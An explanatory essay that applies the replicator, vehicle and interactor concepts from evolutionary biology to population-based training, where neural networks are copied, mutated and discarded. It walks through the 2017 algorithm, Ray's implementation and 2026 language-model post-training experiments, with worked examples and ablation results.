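# Replicators and vehicles in population-based training: what selection acts on when models are copied, merged and discarded

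## Replicators, vehicles and the units of selection

Population-based training trains many neural networks side by side, scores them at intervals, and overwrites weak networks with copies of strong ones. Evolutionary model search is a looser family of methods that also keeps a population of networks and breeds from the best. Both resemble natural selection, since the networks vary, the score serves as fitness, and the better networks leave copies. It is harder to say what selection acts on. When a copy of a strong network replaces a weak one, selection may have favored the strong network's weights, the settings under which training produced those weights, the running program that was scored, or the line of descent that the copy continues. Biologists and philosophers have long had a similar dispute about genes, organisms and groups, under the name of the "units of selection", and it has produced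 some fairly exact terms.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image, as numbers and uses its weights to multiply and add them, layer after layer, to produce an output. All the weights of one model together are its weight set. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out how steeply the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error for that weight and *η*, the learning rate, scales the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that governs training but that gradient descent does not adjust, so a person or an outer procedure has to choose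 it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment, usually with the optimizer state, the running record of recent steps that the training software uses to choose the next one.

### Dawkins' two roles

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that the gene is the unit of selection in sexual species because anything larger, such as an organism or a group, doesn't last long enough. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000) describes the debate that followed. Critics such as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection acts on whole animals, never on a gene in isolation. Godfrey-Smith argues that the two sides accepted the same account of selection but stressed different parts of it. Dawkins was strict about what passes intact down the generations, and Gould about what survives and breeds.

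Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), defines a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and can be regarded as a machine for preserving and spreading them. In a herd of deer where the faster animals escape predators more often, the deer are vehicles and the genes that make some of them fast are replicators. In Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins grants that both are units of selection, in different senses. The replicator is strictly what becomes more or less numerous, while the organism is what biologists see running about and doing things.

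Dawkins did not rank replicators and vehicles equally, though. Wings are for flying and webs are for catching insects, but in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) he called what DNA is for "the forbidden question". He argued that adaptations exist to preserve DNA, and that DNA "itself just is". Over time he gave the vehicle even less importance. He counted a spider's web among the effects of the spider's genes even though it lies outside the spider's body, which made the packaging of traits into bodies seem incidental. By 1994 he was claiming to have coined the word "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it".

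Dawkins named three properties that make a replicator matter to evolution: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. A gene's longevity is how long its sequence survives through successive copies, rather than how long any one molecule lasts. When a cell divides, each of the two copies of a gene has one old strand and one new one, so after several divisions most of the copies contain none of the original matter. Fecundity is the rate at which a replicator yields copies, and copying fidelity is how closely the copies match the original. Genes are copied with very high fidelity, partly because cells have machinery that finds and repairs errors.

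Dawkins also sorted replicators in two independent ways. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd gives his wording in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. An active replicator has some causal influence on its own chance of being propagated; a passive one, such as a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads, has none. A germ-line replicator is the potential ancestor of an endless line of copies, and a dead-end replicator is not. For example, the DNA in a chicken's egg is germ-line, while the DNA in its wing is dead-end, even though the wing's cells copy it every time they divide. Dawkins cared most about replicators that are both active and germ-line, because adaptations that favour their survival should be found throughout the living world.

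The immune system is hard to fit into this scheme. The genes behind B-cells, which make antibodies, mutate at very high rates until some cell produces an antibody that fits an invader. That cell multiplies, and over many rounds its descendants bind the invader more and more tightly. This process has all the characteristics of selection within a single body. Yet the mutated genes are dead-end, since nearly everything the B-cells have gained dies with the body, and the process encourages mutation, whereas the germ line has mechanisms to repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one solution is to clarify what "germ-line" means and drop the assumption that selection always needs very rare mutation. Population-based training also runs for a limited period, and its networks change a great deal between one copy and the next, so they may resemble B-cells more than the deer.

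### How large a replicator is

Copying a page also copies its sentences, words and letters, so it is unclear which of these is the replicator. The same problem arises for DNA, and Dawkins took his answer largely from the biologist George Williams. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams defined an evolutionary gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts with a bias several or many times its "rate of endogenous change". This means selection must be able to make the information more or less common faster than the information mutates or breaks up.

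In sexual species, DNA sequences are broken up mostly by recombination. When a body makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each matching pair line up and swap segments, an event called crossover. Where the two differ, the swap can break up an old sequence and create a new one. The longer a stretch of DNA is, the more likely crossover is to cut it. Suppose that crossover has a chance *r* of occurring between any two adjacent letters of DNA in one generation. A stretch of *L* letters then has a probability of about e^(−*rLt*) of remaining uncut for *t* generations. If *r* is one in a hundred million, a stretch of ten thousand letters lasts for about ten thousand generations, which leaves selection plenty of time to act on it. A chromosome of a hundred million letters is cut about once every generation.

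A gene, in this usage, has no fixed length or sharp boundaries. How much DNA counts as one gene depends on how common sex is, how often crossover happens and how strong selection is. Dawkins accepted that the answer would therefore change if DNA were copied differently. "If there were sex but no crossing-over, each chromosome would be a replicator", he wrote in *The Extended Phenotype*, and where there is no sex at all the entire genome can be one. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had similarly treated the whole genome of an asexual organism as a single gene.

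The geneticist Richard Lewontin also pointed out that, even in sexual species, particular variants of different genes are often inherited together more than chance would predict, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. Where the pattern is strong, single genes do not behave as separate units in reproduction, and Lewontin wanted geneticists to describe populations by whole genomes. On either argument, the size of a replicator depends on what copying keeps together, not on the smallest piece that could in principle be copied. If a procedure only ever copies whole networks, there is no obvious reason to count anything smaller than the full set of weights as a replicator.

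For Dawkins, an organism is never a replicator. One of his reasons, which also rules out long stretches of DNA, is that sex breaks up each organism's combination of genes and makes a new one. That reason does not apply to asexual species, where a daughter can resemble her mother in nearly every detail. His other reason does apply to them, because it is that an organism does not pass on changes to its own structure. An insect that loses a leg still has six-legged young, whereas a mutation in the DNA of its eggs appears in the young and in their own offspring. Some chemical marks that an organism's cells place on its DNA do reach later generations, but the test of whether a change to the original appears in the copy is clear enough. A saved weight set passes it easily, because the file holds whatever numbers training has left there.

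The philosopher David Hull disagreed about asexual organisms and counted them as replicators, because they pass on their structure largely intact. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Hull about asexual organisms but is stricter about sexual ones. Hull allowed that sexual organisms could be replicators in a species with little genetic variation. Godfrey-Smith holds that the child of two parents is never a copy of either, no matter how alike all three are, because neither parent is responsible for the overall likeness. A parent can still pass on replicated parts, as a mother does with her mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside cells that have their own DNA.

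### The objection from copying machinery

Lewontin made a more basic objection in 1991, that genes do not replicate themselves. A complex machinery of proteins makes them, using existing genes as models. If anything should be called self-replicating, he argued, it is the whole organism, and calling genes self-replicating gives them a "mysterious, autonomous power" over the rest of the body. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson similarly worried that the word "replicator" suggests a thing in control of its own destiny.

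The usual reply is an analogy with a photocopier. The machine does all the work, but the words on the new sheet come from the old sheet. Godfrey-Smith turns this reply into a definition, on which Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. X does not have to do the copying, and he remarks that "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator".

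The definition also doesn't require parent and offspring to share any material. Another philosopher, James Griesemer, had proposed replacing replication with a concept of reproduction in which part of the parent's matter goes into the offspring. Retroviruses are a problem for this proposal. Their sequence passes from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and the infected cell builds each new coat from scratch, so the new virus need not contain any piece of the old one. The looser definition is clearly the one to use for computer files, which share only a pattern with their copies.

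But this definition may be too broad. Thumbs help cause similar thumbs in the next generation, in the sense that a parent without thumbs might have had a harder time raising children. If any causal contribution is enough, then thumbs, stomachs and leaves are all replicators, and the term is no longer useful. Godfrey-Smith excludes them by using replicators to explain only how differences pass from parent to offspring, and not how each generation builds another complicated body, which takes the whole life cycle. Offspring can inherit a changed letter in a gene but not a scar on a thumb. He adds that a thing may be a replicator with respect to some changes and not others, depending on what the rest of the machinery can transmit.

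If a gene is only what the machinery copies, as in his account, then being a replicator doesn't make it the author or programmer of the body, though Dawkins often wrote as if it did. The definition of a replicator still holds after Lewontin's objection, but the grander language around it doesn't, or at least needs separate support.

### Hull's interactor

Hull disagreed with Dawkins about vehicles. In his 1980 paper *Individuality and Selection*, he observed that Dawkins gave replicators two roles: producing copies of themselves, and interacting with their surroundings in ways that affect how well they and their copies survive. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and introduced "interactor" for the second. An interactor is anything that interacts with its surroundings as a single, cohesive unit, with the result that some replicators leave more copies than others. Hull defined selection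 as a process in which some interactors die out while others multiply, causing the replicators that produced them to dwindle or spread.

"Vehicle" is a narrower term than Hull's "interactor" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it suggests genes and bodies. Vehicles house replicators, which ride inside and steer, and the only route from one to the other is the development of an embryo into an adult. Many cases of selection don't fit this picture. Transposons are stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves to new places in the genome, and in meiotic drive a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. The traits that matter in such cases belong to the DNA itself, so it is both replicator and interactor, whereas the vehicle picture places the replicator inside something else. Hull also thought of interactors as active, while a vehicle is only driven.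 An interactor is anything that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that changes what gets copied, whatever sort of thing it is and however it relates to the replicators.

This makes "interactor" the safer word for neural networks, where nothing corresponds to an embryo. But Sober and Wilson complained that Hull's formulation is too imprecise to decide hard cases, when there are two candidates for the role at different levels. Godfrey-Smith agrees, though he defends the distinction as generally useful. Much of the trouble comes from averaging. A gene may help its bearers in one setting and harm them in another. If its average effect across all settings counts as the gene's own causal power, nearly every explanation in terms of organisms can be restated in terms of genes, and little is left for any larger interactor to explain. Philosophers never agreed on whether the average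 can be treated this way or whether it hides the real causes, in which case the restatement fails.

Hull used a third term, "evolver", for the thing that changes over time as a result of selection on interactors. He usually applied it to lineages, so a deer's line of descent evolves, not the deer itself.

### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd thought Hull's distinction still left too many issues mixed together, particularly in the disputes over whether selection acts on groups and species. The 2024 revision of her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), separates four questions that people have asked under that one heading.

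Two of these questions are Hull's. The interactor question is which entities selection acts on directly. These could be genes, chromosomes, sperm cells, organisms, groups or whole species. In the herd, they are the individual deer, because speed is a property of the whole animal. The replicator question is which entities pass on their structure, and in the herd these are the genes.

The beneficiary question is who gains from the selection process in the long run. The species or the lineage is a possible answer, though Lloyd reports finding no author who gives it. Dawkins's answer is the surviving lines of genes, because he requires a beneficiary both to end up better off and to stand at the start of the causal chain that leads to the benefit. On this view, deer benefit from being fast, but they are not the ultimate beneficiaries of their speed.

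The last question is which entity manifests the adaptations. Lloyd finds the word "adaptation" ambiguous. Some writers use it for any trait that selection has made common, while others reserve it for traits that selection has built up step by step into something new and well engineered. In her first example, dark peppered moths became more common when soot blackened the English countryside, but dark moths already existed and selection only changed the proportions. In her second, Darwin's finches evolved beaks outside the range of the ancestral population, each suited to a particular diet of seeds. Only the finches have an adaptation in the engineering sense. The distinction also applies to any population that a computer sorts by score, since picking the best of the existing networks differs from producing one that is better than any of them.

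Lloyd's best evidence that the questions need separating is the argument over group selection in the 1960s. Its critics and its main defender both assumed that a group counts as a unit of selection only if it is an interactor and also has adaptations of its own. Group adaptations looked rare, so many biologists concluded that selection between groups hardly mattered. Later experiments in laboratories and breeding programmes showed that selecting whole groups can change a population very effectively, whether or not the groups have adaptations of their own. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, one of the original critics, wrote in 2001 that Lloyd was right about the source of the confusion and that he feared it would not end easily.

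Godfrey-Smith accepts that three of the four questions have factual answers: what replicates, what interacts, and which entity has an adapted structure as one of its parts. Eyes, for example, are parts of organisms and help them see. On the fourth question, he thinks that once we have said which things survived and multiplied, and why, there is no further fact about who "ultimately" benefited. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a population of networks evolves for the good of its weights.

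### Evolution without replicators

Lewontin's 1970 account does not assume, as the discussion so far does, that selection needs something that is copied. He required a population whose members vary, differences in survival and reproduction that depend on that variation, and heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Any mechanism can produce the resemblance. His units are the members of the population that meet these conditions, so, as Lloyd points out, the conditions describe only interactors.

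Selection can raise a population's average even when no offspring matches its parent. Biologists measure heritability, written *h*², as the slope of the line that relates the offspring's trait to the parents'. Suppose half of an asexual population measures 6 and half measures 14, for an average of 10, and only the larger half breeds. If *h*² is one half, the offspring measure 12, midway between their parents' size and the old average. The average has risen by 2, although no member of the old population measured 12. In general, the change in the average, called the response, equals *h*² times *S*, where *S* is the gap between the breeders' average and the whole population's, here 4. If *h*² were 1, the offspring would measure 14, like their parents, and if it were zero, the average would return to 10.

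Exact copying is therefore one end of a scale of heritability. If nothing in the environment disturbs the trait, replication gives a heritability of 1, but any heritability above zero allows evolution by natural selection, though it does not guarantee it. Godfrey-Smith concluded in 2009 that the replicator analysis describes a special case of what the older recipe covers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same view.

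Defenders of the replicator reply that a loose resemblance between parent and offspring is enough for one round of selection, but not for evolution over the long run. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 1995 that continuing and creative evolution requires replicators that can take an indefinitely large number of forms and pass each of them on. Godfrey-Smith accepts that replicators have mattered enormously on Earth, and suspects that they mattered most near the beginning. But he argues that life here just happens to work this way, and that heredity could have worked without them.

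A young bird may learn its song by listening to the adults around it. It hears the song as sound, stores it as a structure in its brain through the months when it is silent, and then sings it to the next listener. Errors at either stage can be passed on, so there is heritable variation for selection to act on. But the song has to change its physical form twice in every generation. Godfrey-Smith is willing to stretch the word "replicator" to cover a simple case like this one. He thinks it becomes less appropriate to look for a replicator as the steps multiply and more outside causes affect the result, and he finds no sharp line at which the concept stops applying.

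## How population-based training copies and discards models

Population-based training began as a way to choose hyperparameters. A training run can take days or weeks, and a badly chosen learning rate can spoil it. Engineers could train many networks side by side with different settings and keep the best one, but then most of the computing went into bad settings. Or they could train one network after another and use each result to choose the next settings, which was slow. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind combined the two approaches in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Their method starts many runs side by side, but a run that is doing badly can copy the weights of a better one and continue from there.

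### The 2017 algorithm

Each member of the population has weights *θ*, hyperparameters *h*, a latest score *p* and a training step count *t*. The weights and hyperparameters are random at the start. Each member then runs the same loop in its own computing job.

The loop starts with a step of gradient descent, which turns the weights *θ* into step(*θ* | *h*), where *h* is the current hyperparameters. A second function, eval, then scores the new weights. This score is the fitness, and it can differ from the error that gradient descent reduces. For a translation network, the fitness was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Gradient descent usually cannot improve BLEU directly, because BLEU does not provide the gradient it needs. Copying can still use BLEU, because it depends only on which of two scores is higher.

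The algorithm then checks whether a member has trained long enough to be considered for replacement, since new settings need time to show their effect. The wait was 1 million to 10 million steps of play for game-playing networks and 2,000 training steps for translation.

Once a member is ready, the exploit step compares it with the others and may overwrite it with a copy of another. The team tried several rules for this step. Truncation selection ranks the whole population by score, and a member in the bottom 20% receives the weights and hyperparameters of a random member of the top 20%. The t-test rule picks one other member at random and compares the last ten game scores of each. It copies the other member only if that member's average is higher and the difference is significant under Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Binary tournament,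 a simpler rule, also picks one other member at random but copies it whenever its score is better.

If the exploit step has brought in new weights, the explore step changes the hyperparameters that came with them, but not the weights themselves. It multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or draws a new value from the original range. The job then scores the model again and resumes training. When the run ends, the algorithm returns the weights with the highest score in the population.

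Population-based training does not need a central program to run it. Each job saves checkpoints and scores to shared storage, and the job with the weak model reads the strong model's checkpoint from there. The strong model's job continues unaffected. Godfrey-Smith's word "replicatee" fits the copied model well, because that model contributes only the pattern.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of copying with a network of two weights, whose score is 1.2 − (*θ*₀² + *θ*₁²). Both weights start at 0.9, and the best possible score is 1.2, with both at zero. The population has two members, one with settings under which training shrinks only the first weight and one with settings under which it shrinks only the second. If they train separately, each ends with one weight at zero and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker member copies the stronger one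 every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its updates, the pair reaches the optimum, because progress made under one setting becomes the starting point for training under another.

Population-based training produced uneven gains on real problems in 2017. Jaderberg and colleagues compared their game-playing networks with a random search using the same number of members. The best agent's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle levels, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. In translation, the BLEU score rose from 22.30 with a heavily hand-tuned schedule to 22.65 with population-based training. For an image-generating network, the Inception score, a measure of image quality, rose from 6.45 to 6.89.

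### One round with four models

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, have scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50, for an average of 65. One fifth of four is less than one, so we round up to one and replace the worst model with a copy of the best. D's job loads A's checkpoint, and the scores become 80, 70, 60 and 80, for an average of 72.5.

The copy consists of A's weights, A's hyperparameters and usually A's optimizer state. D's job loses its old weights and hyperparameters, along with anything useful that only D had found in training. The job continues with the same share of the computing hardware and the same place in the population. A, B and C do not change. The explore step then alters D's new hyperparameters, so if A has a learning rate of 0.001, D continues with 0.0008 or 0.0012.

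The average has risen by 7.5 points although no model has learned anything. The response to selection equals *h*² times *S*, where *h*² is heritability (unrelated to the hyperparameters) and *S* is the breeders' average minus the original population's average. If we count each model once for every place it fills after the round, A counts twice and D not at all, so the breeders' average is 72.5 and *S* is 7.5. The response is also 7.5, so the heritability is 1.

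But the best score is still 80. If the models never trained again, a second round would replace C and raise the average to 77.5, and a third would replace B. All four would then be identical, and selection would have no further effect. Only further training can produce a score above 80. Copying helps by giving more of the computing to A's weights, under two slightly different settings, but it also reduces the variety in the population. In the Atari experiments, populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less consistent results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for steady improvement.

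D may also have been a model worth keeping. A model with a low learning rate can score poorly early on and do better later, but selection on current scores removes it before it can improve. Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, reports this problem from a project in which Waymo and DeepMind trained a network to detect pedestrians and cyclists. To address it, the engineers divided the population into "niches" and let models compete only within their own. Population-based training still produced 24% fewer false detections than a hand-tuned network. A game-playing agent can also score highly and be copied because it happened to find a reward early, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes the process as replacing unfortunate agents with luckier ones.

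Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analyse a softer rule than discarding the lowest scorers. Every model is equally likely to be replaced, whatever its score. The chance that model *i* is the donor is e^(*F*ᵢ) divided by the sum of e^*F* over the whole population, where *F* is fitness. If ten points of score count as one unit of fitness, A is the donor about 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. So D can occasionally be copied, and A can be replaced. Each update still creates one model and deletes another, so the population stays the same size.

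### Places and their contents

"Member D" names a place in the population whose contents change. The network in that place after the round is unrelated to the one there before. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) uses "worker" and "population member" interchangeably, and describes the weak member as discarding "its own state" before copying another's.

Ray's *PopulationBasedTraining*, part of a widely used open-source library, still uses 1.2 and 0.8 as its default factors for changing settings, and by default it copies from the top quarter of the population to the bottom quarter. The source code calls each member a "trial" and gives it an identifier. To clone trial A into trial D, Ray gives D new settings and points it to A's latest checkpoint, but D keeps its identifier. If A has a log of past changes to its settings, Ray also copies that over D's log and adds the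 latest change at the end. The log in D's folder then records the history of the weights copied from A.

A member, understood as a place in the population, is like a nest box. Different birds may use the box in successive years, so "the box did better this year" need not mean that any bird improved. Likewise, member D can go from 50 to 80 in one round without any model improving. The box is not a replicator, because birds do not produce more boxes by breeding in it. The number of places in population-based training is also fixed from the start, so selection cannot make members, in this sense, more common.

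Population-based training does not need fixed places in the population where one model overwrites another. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that divides training into short sessions. Each session starts from a saved checkpoint, trains for a limited number of steps, and records the identifier of its parent session. It then competes with another recent session, and the winner becomes the parent of the next. The loser has no child from that contest, but its checkpoint is not overwritten, though an optional clean-up program may delete it later. This version can carry out the same kind of selection as the original because selection depends on which checkpoint the next session starts from, not on whether the losing model is overwritten.

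Copying also reproduces the weights exactly. The recipient's job loads the same numbers that the donor's job saved, so the two networks would give the same answers under the same conditions. In DNA, by contrast, many mutations are copying errors. Population-based training makes its deliberate random changes only to the hyperparameters. Borghi and colleagues represent this in their equations by giving each new model its donor's exact weights and a randomly altered version of its donor's hyperparameters. The two sets of weights stop matching as soon as training resumes, because each model now has its own hyperparameters.

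The copy matches the donor's last checkpoint, but when jobs work at their own pace, the donor may have trained further since saving it. A copy can also be partial, because some hyperparameters affect the network's shape and a checkpoint from a network of one shape doesn't fully fit another. In such cases, Li and colleagues' system loads only the weights whose names match in both networks. This still replicates the matching parts, but not the full weight set.

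### Population-Based Post-Training

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple adapted the method to large language models. They start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. This training makes answers that pass the check more likely. It can be unstable, and a model whose performance collapses may not recover with more training, so copies of models that are still performing well are useful. The nearest earlier work, *PopuLoRA* (2026), evolves separate populations of teachers and students, whereas here all the members of the population train on the same tasks.

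The population has eight members. They share one base model, whose weights never change, and each trains its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies what the base model does. Copying one member to another replaces only the adapter, because the rest of the network is identical. After each scored evaluation, a member's job saves a record of the member's trained weights, optimizer state, hyperparameters, score and running time so far to shared storage.

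The original algorithm compares each member's latest score. This works poorly for language models, because a change of settings can make a training step many times longer or shorter, and a member may look better only because it has used more computing. Population-Based Post-Training instead compares members at equal running time. If one member has run for 20 hours and another for 30, the software compares the first member's score with the last score the second recorded in its first 20 hours. It leaves out members whose jobs have stalled.

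The software then keeps the member as it is, perturbs its hyperparameters, or replaces it with a copy. With all eight members in the comparison, only the bottom two can be perturbed or replaced. Let *b* be the best score in the comparison and *s* the standard deviation of the scores. The software replaces one of the bottom two if it trails the best by more than *s* or 5% of *b*, whichever is larger. If the gap is smaller than that but still more than 0.1*s* and more than 2% of *b*, the software only perturbs the member's hyperparameters.

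For example, if the best score is 60 and the standard deviation is 2, the two thresholds are 3 points and 1.2 points. A bottom member that scores 59 stays as it is, one that scores 58 keeps its weights but gets new settings, and one that scores 56 loses its weights. Xu and colleagues made the rule this cautious because scores from their small tests are noisy and because frequent replacement makes the population less diverse. The middle option also lets a member's settings change while its weights stay the same, which the original 2017 algorithm doesn't allow.

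Replacement here mixes donor and recipient more than before. The recipient gets all of the donor's trained weights and optimizer state, but each hyperparameter has an equal chance of coming from the donor or staying as it was. The software then changes each hyperparameter with a probability of one in five, scaling numerical ones up or down by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. These hyperparameters include the learning rate, the training objective and the randomness of the model's answers during evaluation. The recipient keeps its own running-time clock and step counter, whereas Ray sets the recipient's clock to the donor's.

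These rules give each place a busy history. In one run on logic puzzles, the eight members went through 205 distinct combinations of settings.

The main comparison is with eight models that start from the same base model and train with the same computing resources but never copy one another. One version of this comparison uses Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, on Nemotron, a collection of tasks from Nvidia covering science questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The test tasks were not used to make decisions about copying. Over the last fifth of training, the population averaged 63.8% on the test, and the independent models averaged 55.0%.

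Most of the difference comes from the weaker models. Xu and colleagues picked the best and worst model in each group by their scores on the separate tasks that guided copying. On the test, the worst model in the population scored 15.4 points higher than the worst independent model (64.0% against 48.6%), while the best scored 4.7 points higher than its independent counterpart (64.1% against 59.4%). We would expect this pattern from the four-model example, because copying raises the bottom of a population immediately but raises the top only through later training.

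The population's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points against 3.4 for the independent models. Models that keep copying one another aren't eight separate trials of the method, so the 0.6 points shouldn't be read as a margin of error. The researchers also ran two separate populations on a smaller model, which gives better evidence that the result is repeatable. These finished at 60.6% and 59.8%, compared with 49.3% for independent training.

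### Stored checkpoints as ancestors

In the 2017 algorithm, a donor is a current member of the population, but Population-Based Post-Training also uses older saved records as donors. It keeps every saved record for the whole run. When a member needs new weights, the software makes a pool of the current top members and up to ten older records. An older record qualifies if its score is at least as high as the best in the current comparison and its running time is no later than the recipient's. The software then picks a donor from the pool at random.

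Suppose member 5 scores 62 after 20 hours, and then its training goes wrong. At 26 hours a copy of member 2 overwrites it. No job is now running the weights that scored 62, or anything descended from them, and in the original algorithm that line would normally end there. But the 20-hour record is still in storage. At 30 hours member 7 falls far behind, when the best score in its comparison is only 61. The old record qualifies as a donor, and member 7 may continue from it. Older records can come from any member, so a member can even receive its own earlier weights.

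A set of weights can last through successive copies, as a gene does. It can also sit unchanged in a file, with no copy running anywhere, and still become the ancestor of later models, much as a dormant seed can sprout years after the plant that produced it has died.

Within a run, whether a set of weights counts as a germ-line or a dead-end replicator in Dawkins's sense depends largely on the rules for storage. In Ray, a user who keeps only one or two checkpoints per trial risks having a checkpoint deleted before another trial can copy it. In Population-Based Post-Training, a record whose score is too low to qualify now may qualify later if the current members get worse. Overwriting a member therefore removes a running model, but its weights are certain to be a dead end only when the last saved copy is gone or the run is over.

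## Whether selection favours the weights, the hyperparameters or both

When population-based training replaces a weak model with a copy of a strong one, it usually copies both the weights and the hyperparameters, so either could be responsible if the population then improves. Researchers can separate their effects by ablation, which means removing one part of a method and measuring how much worse it performs. In this case, they can copy only the weights or only the hyperparameters. If selection stops working when they no longer copy one of the two, that one is a good candidate for the replicator.

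### Copying one without the other

In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the effects of copying weights, hyperparameters or both on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D games and mazes, with 20 agents in each population. In one version, the agents trained separately, each with its own fixed hyperparameters. In another, weak agents received the hyperparameters of strong ones, with the usual random changes, but kept their own weights. In a third, weak agents received the weights of strong ones but kept their own hyperparameters, which never changed. The full method copied both.

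| Level | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Mean | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters gave the highest mean, about 11 points above no copying. Copying only hyperparameters gave a much lower mean than no copying. Copying only weights gave a slightly lower mean than no copying, although Jaderberg and colleagues report "some increase in performance" from it.

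The disagreement may come from how one averages the levels. Jaderberg and colleagues plotted their results as improvements over separate training. If we divide each weights-only score by the no-copying score on the same level and average the ratios, copying weights alone is about 5% ahead, because its gains were on the two levels with the lowest scores. Leaving out the horseshoe level would also put it ahead, by 54.9 to 50.9.

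A ranking that changes with the type of average, or with one level out of four, is weak evidence. The published scores for these agents also lack margins of error. Copying both weights and hyperparameters beat no copying on all four levels, but if each level were a coin toss, that would happen one time in sixteen.

Hyperparameters may have done so badly alone because a strong agent's settings suit only weights like its own. A low learning rate, for example, lets a skilled agent make fine adjustments, but a weak agent that receives it may learn too slowly to catch up. If this explanation is right, copying the settings without the weights would lose their value.

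### Selection among weights under identical settings

The 2026 experiments with language models give clearer results. Xu and colleagues trained eight models on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, from a deliberately poor starting configuration that doubled the learning rate and loosened the limits on how far each update could move a model. When trained independently, the models improved at first and then got worse, averaging 40.87% on the test over the last fifth of training. The average was 70.07% with copying but no mutation of the hyperparameters, and 76.40% with both copying and mutation.

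In the runs with copying but no mutation, all eight members had the same hyperparameters throughout, so copying a model could not change any settings. The models differed only in their weights and optimizer state, because they started from different random seeds. Selection among weights was therefore enough to produce 29.2 of the 35.5 points that the full method gained, or 82%. This share could be different if mutation were added before copying, but Xu and colleagues did not test mutation without copying from the poor start. Some of the gain must also come simply from replacing models that had collapsed.

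Mutation still accounted for the last six points. The median learning rate in the full population fell from 0.0001 to 0.000027 by the end of the run, below the 0.00005 that Xu and colleagues had chosen by hand for their main experiments. When they started from the hand-tuned configuration, mutation made almost no difference. Independent models averaged 75.40%, copying without mutation 77.73%, and the full method 77.59%. Copying also produced most of the gain in the two-weight toy problem from 2017, and random changes to the settings added little.

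Xu and colleagues tested mutation without copying on the Nemotron tasks. The software changed the hyperparameters of lagging models as usual, but no model received anything from another. Mutation alone averaged 52.19%, compared with 49.28% for independent training and 60.57% for the full method. On the harder of two test sets from AppWorld, where agents write code to do everyday tasks, mutation alone gave no benefit. It averaged 56.53%, compared with 56.83% for independent training and 63.18% for the full method.

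This tests mutation rather than selection on hyperparameters. A lagging model gets random new settings, but good settings never become more common, because nothing copies them. Variety without selection is not enough either. In another Nemotron experiment, Xu and colleagues gave eight models the same varied starting settings as the full population and then trained them separately. They averaged 45.89%, lower than when all eight used the hand-tuned settings. The model that did best on the separate validation tasks scored 60.01% on the test and the one that did worst scored 36.69%, so selection would have had plenty of variation to act on.

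Copying weights alone can help or harm training. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, 32 agents learned to control simulated robots, all with the same default hyperparameters. Ordinary population-based training, which here only copied weights, beat separate training on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. But it could also fall behind, because repeated copying used up the variety in the population. On those two tasks, it did worse when the hyperparameters could vary than when they were fixed. So selection on hyperparameters can take away some of the gain from selection on weights.

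One variant of population-based training never copies hyperparameters. In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), nine agents train in parallel, and an agent that does significantly worse than another chosen at random copies that agent's weights but keeps its own hyperparameters. Good weights can therefore "jump" from one configuration to another. The hyperparameters are part of the weights' environment. They affect how well the weights do, but they can't be replicators because the algorithm doesn't copy them.

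### Giving the hyperparameters to fresh models

If the gains from selection were in the hyperparameters, a new model trained with those hyperparameters should benefit from them. Xu and colleagues tested this on Nemotron by combining the final settings of all eight members into one configuration, using the median for numerical settings and a majority vote for the others, and training eight fresh models with it. The fresh models did better than models with the original hand-tuned settings, but not as well as those trained with the full method. Jaderberg and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with the final hyperparameters from DeepMind Lab.

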